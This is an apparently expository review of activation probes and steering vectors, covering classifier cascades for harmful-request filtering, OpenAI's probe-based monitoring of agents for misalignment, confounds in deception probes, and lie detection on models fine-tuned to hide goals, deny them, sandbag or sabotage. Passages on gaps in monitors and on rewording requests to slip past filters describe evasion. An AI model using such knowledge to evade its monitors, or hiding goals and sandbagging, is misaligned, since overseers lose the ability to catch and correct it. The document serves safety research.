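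A probe's design affected its test error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points across the designs, compared with using a typical starting point. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design, with a typical starting point for each, reduced test error from 6.4 to 2.5 per cent.

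### What a second stage does to false alarms

In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests in a million, a probe with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would still raise about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones. A system that blocked everything the probe flagged would block about 11 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

A cascade sends the flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier before the system acts on them. Suppose the second classifier confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and clears 98 per cent of the false ones.

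| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the probe | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After the second stage | 85.5 | 20 | 81% |

The second-stage classifier, which needs more computation than the probe, reads only 1,090 of a million exchanges. But the system misses slightly more harmful exchanges, 14.5 per cent instead of 10, because the second stage wrongly clears a few and can't recover the ten that the probe missed. Developers therefore tend to set a low threshold for the probe and accept more false alarms, which use some computation but don't affect users.

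The 98 per cent in this example may be hard to achieve because it applies only to harmless exchanges that the probe has already wrongly flagged. If the same features cause errors in both classifiers, the second will clear far fewer of these exchanges. Two classifiers that make different mistakes can be more useful together than two that are individually more accurate but make the same ones.

Probes tend to fall behind language models at low false positive rates. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes had AUROCs comparable to those of medium-sized language models. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, however, their best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. These tests probably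 overstate the performance of all the classifiers somewhat, because GPT-4o assigned the labels and the researchers removed conversations whose stakes it found ambiguous.

For the same reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. They put these rates on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10.

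### Where to set the thresholds

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it without further checks if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies prompts with scores in between. In the simpler design in the example above, the second stage checks everything the probe flags.

The cost per exchange is

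C = C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ the cost of the language model and f the share of exchanges that reach it. Suppose the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as running the guarded model and the second classifier costs 25 per cent as much. Running the classifier on everything adds 25 per cent to the bill. Sending it 8 per cent of the traffic adds 0.1 + 0.08 × 25, or 2.1 per cent. Most of that still comes from the second stage, so making the probe even cheaper would save almost nothing, while a more accurate probe that escalates less would save a lot.

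In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a cascade that combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about one fiftieth as much to run as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

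These improvements are uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also chose the best settings from the test results, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is, but they don't consider this a serious problem because they varied only one quantity. The cost savings are much better established than the accuracy gains.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect with only one threshold. They put a moving-average probe in front of their largest model, which cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance. In some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large model alone. They attribute this to the two classifiers making different errors, so the probe clears many harmless prompts that the large model would have flagged.

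McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model a fixed percentage of conversations, those with probe scores closest to the median, and averaged the two classifiers' scores. This helped even when the language model had one billion parameters and did worse on its own than the probe. But the rule depends on the mix of conversations in their test data. Half were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1 per cent were high-stakes, the median would lie among the clearly harmless conversations, and the rule would escalate those instead of the doubtful ones.

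A probe can also adapt to a new setting with little labelled data. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the intended use significantly improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted as a classifier.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

The Gemini probes check only the user's prompt. Anthropic's newer system also checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off partway through. It uses what Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request because some answers look harmless by themselves. The system is meant to prevent Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

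A probe that checks unfinished answers must give a score after every token, but each training label applies to a complete exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless explanation and only one later turns harmful, training with an ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 0.5, because half the examples with that opening are labelled harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues smooth the probe's raw scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it, so that one unusual token can't trigger a refusal. In deployment, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

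They then weight the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, which gives weights of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.03, compared with 1.73 under equal weights, because the low scores at the opening add almost nothing to it. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 4.0, compared with 1.4 under equal weights. Training therefore penalises a single confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

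The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system's safeguards to find its weaknesses. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Both changes together worked better than either alone, and using neither was worst. Probes that used every layer did better than those that used fewer, letting through about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. This was almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

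In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7, so a low enough classifier score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score. Keeping the probe's score in the formula helps because the two make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate language-model classifiers did. The researchers tuned the weights in such combinations on the same data they used to measure success, so the gain may be slightly overstated, though equal weights worked nearly as well.

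Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. In a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99 per cent of what it received. The refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were justified. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

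The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained seriously harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
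| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving comes from using a probe in place of the first stage of the cascade of two language models. That stage accounted for 77 per cent of the cascade's computation because it had to read everything. The probe removes nearly all of that and leaves the second stage, with a relative compute of about 6.4. The second stage also handles 5.5 per cent of the traffic instead of 10, which reduces its relative compute to 3.5, the published figure for the whole system.

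Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent in Anthropic's original published system. That is a large improvement, and the probe also greatly reduced the computation the filter needs, but the two designs in the middle of the table refused even less often.

The evidence that it is also harder to defeat is weaker. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the true rate were the same as for the cascade of two language models, they would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and would have a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, the chance would be about 12 per cent. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but people learn from their failures. The results are good evidence that the newer system is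 roughly as robust as its predecessors, but one vulnerability is too little data to show that it is more robust, and determined adversaries still get past filters of this kind.

### Personal data and misbehaving agents

Companies also use probes for problems other than dangerous requests. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal data in the traffic of AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes take sparse autoencoder features as input instead of raw activations. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, claims that these probes transferred from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes, and performed about as well as a language model judge at far lower cost. Privacy may be why the probes were trained on synthetic data, so good transfer would be valuable, but the claim comes from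 the vendor and its customer.

OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents for signs of misalignment, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of a monitoring system, followed by a language model that reviews the agent's activity, then an investigating agent, then an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI has set the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Reinforcement learning runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go directly to the reviewing model, as does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

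OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A probe trained on examples of known behaviour may have learned the wording of those examples rather than the behaviour.

A random sample of this size is a weak safeguard, since 95 per cent of the cases the probes miss still go unreviewed. It is more useful for estimating how many cases they miss. If the reviewer finds two serious cases in the sample, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 40 in all. This estimate is rough when cases are rare. Even if the probes miss 40 cases, there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. The estimate also includes only misbehaviour that the reviewing model can recognise.

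## Do probes detect the behaviour or something that accompanies it?

A probe learns to separate two sets of examples, and training favours whichever difference separates them most cleanly. If the examples used to train a deception probe also differ in topic, style, prompt wording or origin, the probe may rely on that difference, called a confound, instead of on deception. Test data from the same source won't reveal this problem, because the same difference separates the classes there too.

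### A probe that mostly detects role-play

Suppose a researcher collects honest answers by asking ordinary questions and lies by telling the model to play a dishonest character. Every deceptive item then contains a role-play instruction, and no honest item does. For simplicity, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, r, which measures role-play, and d, which measures deception. Both average 0 in the honest items. In the deceptive items, r averages 2 and d averages 1. Within each class, r and d are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 respectively.

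For data like these, the best weight for each number is the gap between its two class averages divided by its variance. That gives 2/0.25 = 8 for r and 1/1 = 1 for d, so the probe is

p = sigmoid(8r + d − 8.5).

On new items from the same source, this probe has an AUROC of 0.998. But it gives a typical honest answer in character (r = 2, d = 0) a deception score of 0.9994, and a typical lie without role-play (r = 0, d = 1) a score of 0.0006. On conversations without role-play, its AUROC is 0.57, although scoring by d alone would give 0.76.

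The researcher can fix this by adding examples of honest role-play and of lies without role-play until role-play is equally common in both classes. The probe's weight on r then falls to zero, and its AUROC is 0.76 with or without role-play. The new probe also scores 0.76 on the original test data, where the flawed probe scored 0.998. A developer who compared the two only on those data would choose the flawed one.

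### Prompts, keywords and datasets

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a real case much like this one. Kumar asked four Gemma 3 models factual questions, with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that called for either honest or false answers. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998, but in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" cases the model answered correctly anyway. The probe on the largest model detected these cases about as well as the ones with false answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively. It therefore can't be detecting whether the answer is false. Kumar notes that it might be detecting an intention to deceive, or simply the deceptive prompt.

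The same probe did badly on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.460 on role-play and 0.147, far below chance, on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs.

Single words can also be a confound. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes depended on those words, but a loss of information alone would only have lowered the AUROC to chance, or 0.5. Instead, the probes still separated the two classes but usually scored benign requests as more malicious than malicious ones.

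Probes for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, may instead detect format, because benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout that everyday requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that when researchers partly separated a prompt's layout from its purpose, the probes responded overwhelmingly to the layout and failed on free-form prompts.

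When each class comes from its own dataset, it may be impossible to tell what a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each testing a different type of reasoning. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy. They then subtracted whatever a regression could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

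The experiment can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probe had detected only format, because each type of reasoning had just one source. Subtracting the average activation for a source also subtracts the average for its type of reasoning, so a linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three types differently. Settling the question would require several sources for each type.

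### Probes for lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, made lie detection a leading use of probes. It reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained the probe on unfinished factual statements that followed a system prompt encouraging either honesty or deception. During training, the probe reads the last few tokens before each statement breaks off, and in use it averages its scores over the whole response.

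Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96 per cent only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, not average scores for whole responses. With the threshold set as the original paper described, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the deceptive responses in the role-play data.

They then compared detectors in two settings. In one, they used 64 different prompts to get the model to lie about trivia it knew. In the other, they had fine-tuned the model to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms". The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5.

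| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold barely separated them from honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary responses, and most lies and honest denials evidently scored on the same side of it. A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers kept only lies for which the reasoning showed that the lying model knew the truth.

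The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method also did poorly on *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a wider test that includes both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, both were close to chance in many settings. But some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. In one setting, it counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly when nothing suggests a harmful purpose. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for these questions, that model disagreed with the key in 34 per cent of the cases counted as lies and 13 per cent of those counted as honest.

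Labels are a more basic problem for lie detection than for most uses of probes, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the statement without any underlying belief, so a probe that gives the statement a low score for lying could be correct.

Larger detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, instead of training a probe. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, as models trained on false denials about text art also recognised deliberately bad chess. Training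 on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

Deception may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a larger one. Some may represent kinds of deception and others things that merely accompany it, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

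### Broader training data

The natural remedy is to train on more kinds of example, but how much this helps depends on the property being detected. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trains probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property covers four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, these include conversations with unjustified refusals and conversations with replies that embellish a text.

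| Property | Synthetic examples of one kind needed for half the gain | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe needs about the same amount of data to learn any single kind of example for all three properties. The properties differ in how well training on one kind generalizes to other kinds. A developer can therefore train a high-stakes probe on medical conversations and expect reasonable results elsewhere, but needs to train an instruction-following probe on nearly every type of failure. The lie-detection results suggest that deception is closer to instruction-following in this respect.

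Training on more varied data has also had mixed results for deception probes. Kumar rewrote the test conversations in eight styles, such as pirate talk and formal prose, and the probe on the largest model fell to chance performance. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. That removes style as a confound, but the honest and deceptive conversations still had different system prompts. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding more datasets to the training mix did not help with unfamiliar lies. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, more varied training data slightly lowered the Apollo probe's median accuracy.

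The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, which uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In many of them, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or dishonest answer, and then comes a true or false reply. All four combinations appear, so a dishonest first answer doesn't reveal whether the final reply is false. Adding training data kept improving accuracy at detecting sabotage by AI agents, up to the full training set. In one set of sabotage tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that saw only the agents' actions.

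That comparison slightly favours the probe. The agents had instructions to pursue a hidden task, which could have affected their activations, while the language models could not see the agents' system prompts. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting the steps before an agent began its hidden task as harmless, so the probe had to do more than recognise the instruction.

Choosing better directions can help even without new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using only role-play lies. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on each test's own data reached at least 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed.

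They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. A language model read the texts at both ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast would apply beyond role-play. Using only the 19 best-rated directions raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing directions with the help of labelled sandbagging examples raised the sandbagging AUROC to 0.832, so better directions existed, but the language model's ratings mostly failed to identify them.

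### Asking the question first

In prompted probing, Tillman and Mossing insert the text to be checked into a template that asks the model about it, for example whether it contains violence. They then train a linear probe on the activation of the last token, just before the model would answer. The question is meant to make the relevant property stand out more from everything else in the activation.

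Tillman and Mossing found that this worked better than ordinary probing, especially with few labelled examples. It also helped when the training and test texts were in different languages, or when only one of the two sets consisted of conversations. They recommend it whenever the extra computation is available.

The amount of computation depends on whether the questions come before or after the text. Suppose a developer checks a 1,000-token text for ten kinds of content, using 20 tokens per question. If each question comes before the text, the model has to process the text again each time, for a total of about 10,200 tokens. If the questions come afterwards, it can process the text once and reuse the result, for a total of 1,200. Either way, prompted probing loses much of the computational saving that makes probes attractive, because it can't simply reuse the activations from the original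 conversation.

Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe is a version of the same method, and their results suggest that it helps with confounds. When a prompt made a model hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Apollo probe was near chance, while the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The "did you lie?" probe did much worse on models fine-tuned to behave the same way, so asking the question helped with a new kind of lie but didn't fully make up for the effects of training.

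When another pass through the model is impractical, Tillman and Mossing recommend using sparse autoencoder features. They take the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the text, keep the 1,000 or so features whose averages differ most between the classes, and train a linear probe on those. In their tests, these probes outperformed probes on raw activations. Other studies they cite found little or no benefit from sparse autoencoder features unless the researchers took the maximum over tokens.

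Sparse features can make a confound easier to notice, but they don't remove it. In the role-play example, a role-play feature would be among the first this procedure selected. If the feature has an accurate name, a developer can notice it among the largest weights and correct the training data, which is much harder with several thousand unnamed numbers.

### Checks to ask for

A reader can't tell from a high AUROC alone whether a probe has a confound, but some simple checks help.

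Control labels test how much a probe could have learned by itself. Yoo and Skapars cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 argument that a probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task instead of finding something the model already represents. To check this, a researcher can randomly label each topic in the data "deceptive" or "honest", train a probe on those labels, and test it on new conversations about the same topics. If this probe scores 93 per cent and one trained on the real labels scores 95 per cent, memorising topics could explain almost all of the second probe's success.

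Testing a probe on a held-out source is more demanding than testing it on held-out examples. The researcher leaves an entire dataset out of training, including its prompts and the model that wrote it. In the role-play example, the AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.57 if the new source had no role-play.

A text-only baseline trained on the same labels shows whether the activations add anything, but only if it is given all the text the model was given. Kumar compared the probes with a classifier based on word frequencies, which scored close to chance. That classifier was presumably given only the answers, because the honest and deceptive system prompts would have revealed the labels. Its low score therefore doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting the system prompt.

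The most informative check tests the probe on matched pairs that differ only in the behaviour. For most tests of harmful replies, Checkervarty paired each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognises only the topic scores at chance.

*Telling FIBS* holds the text constant. Two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. No text classifier could tell the two denials apart, but a probe on the models' activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths. The researchers suspect that this last model doesn't always believe it has the goal, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

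These results are good evidence that activations can contain information about honesty that the text lacks, but they don't show that a probe is needed to extract it. After asking each model whether it had been truthful, the researchers also compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe.

### When a surface cue is good enough

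A filter can work by detecting something that accompanies the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will help catch bad behaviour. They consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods. A detector that responds to something correlated with lying can satisfy the weak hope, because the aim is to prevent harm whatever the model believes.

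Whether a cue is good enough depends on where the filter runs. Suppose a filter flags all role-play, and that in every million exchanges, 100 are deceptive and 90 of those involve role-play. In a bank's customer service, perhaps 50 honest exchanges per million would also involve role-play, so 90 of the 140 flags would be correct. In an app for writing stories, with 200,000 honest role-plays per million exchanges, only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

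The cue also has to be hard to leave out of a request when a user is trying to evade the filter. A user who learns that role-play triggers the filter can often make the same request without role-play. It is much harder to ask how to synthesise a particular nerve agent without mentioning chemistry, so a probe that relies on chemical vocabulary may remain useful for longer. However, it will also flag harmless questions from many chemistry students.

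## How well does adding a vector to the activations steer a model?

Steering, unlike filtering, changes the text a model writes. If a direction in activation space correlates with a behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, shifting the activations in that direction should produce more of the behaviour. On average this works for many behaviours, but the effect varies widely across behaviours, models and even prompts.

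### Building a steering vector

The most studied method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed on Llama 2 models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the procedure in detail. One of the behaviours is a preference for small immediate rewards. A training question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. The researcher runs it through the model twice, with the letter of the impatient answer appended in one run and the letter of the patient answer in the other, and stores the activation at that letter each time. Everything before the letter is identical, so the difference between the two activations should reflect the choice. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

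v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation with the impatient answer and hᵢ⁻ the activation with the patient one. Subtracting the mean patient activation from the mean impatient one gives the same vector. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector might simply encode the letter B, so the letters have to vary across the questions.

A few hundred questions are usually enough to determine the direction of a steering vector. For most of the 36 behaviours that Braun tested, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) An earlier method, Activation Addition, used only one pair of texts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

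The researcher then chooses a layer and a strength α, usually by trying several. Layers near the middle of the network tend to work best, and a vector loses much of its effect at a layer far from the one it came from. During generation, the system replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

for each token after the user's prompt. The later layers process h′ as they would any other activation.

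### Adding a direction or removing it

Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1) and the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Adding it with α = 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4), or (3.8, 3.4). The inner product h·v, which measures how far the activation extends along v, rises from 2 to 5.

Removing a direction, also called ablation, sets that inner product to zero:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Here h·v is 2, so the result is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6).

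Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts only the component that each activation has along the direction. A second activation, (1, 0.5), has an inner product of 1 with v, and removal turns it into (0.4, −0.3). Adding v with α = −2 would remove the direction exactly from the first activation, but it would change the second's inner product with v from 1 to −1. A fixed subtraction can therefore push a model towards the opposite of a behaviour that it was hardly showing. Removal avoids this, but it offers no choice of strength and can't amplify the behaviour.

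Steering strengths (α) are hard to compare between papers. Braun keeps the vector at its original length, so α = 1 moves an activation by the average difference between the two kinds of answer. Other researchers first scale the vector to length 1, so the same α produces a shift of a different size.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

CAA requires the researcher to name a behaviour in advance and have examples of it. A sparse autoencoder supplies a ready-made list of directions. To steer with one, the researcher picks a feature by its label and uses its decoder direction d in place of v. The researcher can also clamp the feature to a chosen value c, which adds (c − z)d to the activations if the feature's current value is z. With c = 10, clamping adds 8d at a token where the feature's value is 2, and 10d where the feature is inactive.

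Anthropic made this technique widely known in 2024. Its researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. This showed that a feature can influence behaviour, but a model that keeps mentioning a bridge isn't very useful. Later that year, Anthropic tested feature steering on social biases. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites that study, among several others, as evidence of a trade-off between control over a model and its general abilities.

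### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with the usual ways of changing a model's behaviour. The task was to make the model include a given concept while it followed an ordinary, unrelated instruction. They took 500 concepts from the feature labels of public sparse autoencoders for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept.

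A language model judged each response and gave it 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A steered model therefore gets no credit for mentioning the concept in a reply that ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

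The table averages the published scores over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
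| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting was the best method overall, and its lead grew with model size. Another language model wrote instructions to include the concept, and the researchers placed them before the request. The larger model followed these instructions much better, but it was no easier to steer with a difference-in-means vector.

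An average of 0.24 out of 2 probably means that many responses failed completely. For example, if successful responses typically score 1.2 and the rest score 0, about one response in five succeeds. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better because it trains the vector to produce the desired responses as well as to detect the concept. But it needs a training run for each concept, so it lacks some of the simplicity that makes steering attractive.

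The probes steered poorly even though they were very good at recognising concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.940. Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar gap. When the researchers used labelled data to pick the feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the features' labels, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A later section covers this gap between detection and steering, including a failed attempt to steer along hallucination probes.

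AxBench may make steering look worse than it is for two reasons. First, automated systems wrote the labels for the sparse autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. A feature with the wrong label scores badly even if it consistently steers the model towards something else. Second, the task suits prompting, since "mention this concept" is easy to put into words. Goyal and Daumé also object in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that AxBench requires the concept even where it makes no sense in the answer, and doesn't properly measure whether steering leaves everything else unchanged.

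The low ranking of sparse autoencoders is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in reply that they can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B with material from Stack Exchange forums.

### A positive average and many reversals

An average score can also hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the developer intended. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it.

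For each test question, they measured how much steering changed the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Suppose the logits for "Yes" and "No" are 1.0 and 0.5 without steering, and 1.4 and 1.2 with it. Both logits rise, but the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. If steering was meant to favour "Yes", this counts as a reversal, because the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" falls from 62 to 55 per cent, even though "Yes" still has the higher logit.

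Steering had a positive effect on average, but it moved answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. The average can be good despite these failures because, for example, if two thirds of the questions gain 1.5 and the rest lose 0.6, the average gain is 0.8.

Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers compared seven kinds, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some with five worked examples and some with the answer already filled in. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly worked better than the rest. More data is also unlikely to help much. Vectors from different random samples of 200 or more questions were almost identical (cosine similarity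 above 0.99), so the remaining errors are not due to noise in estimating the average.

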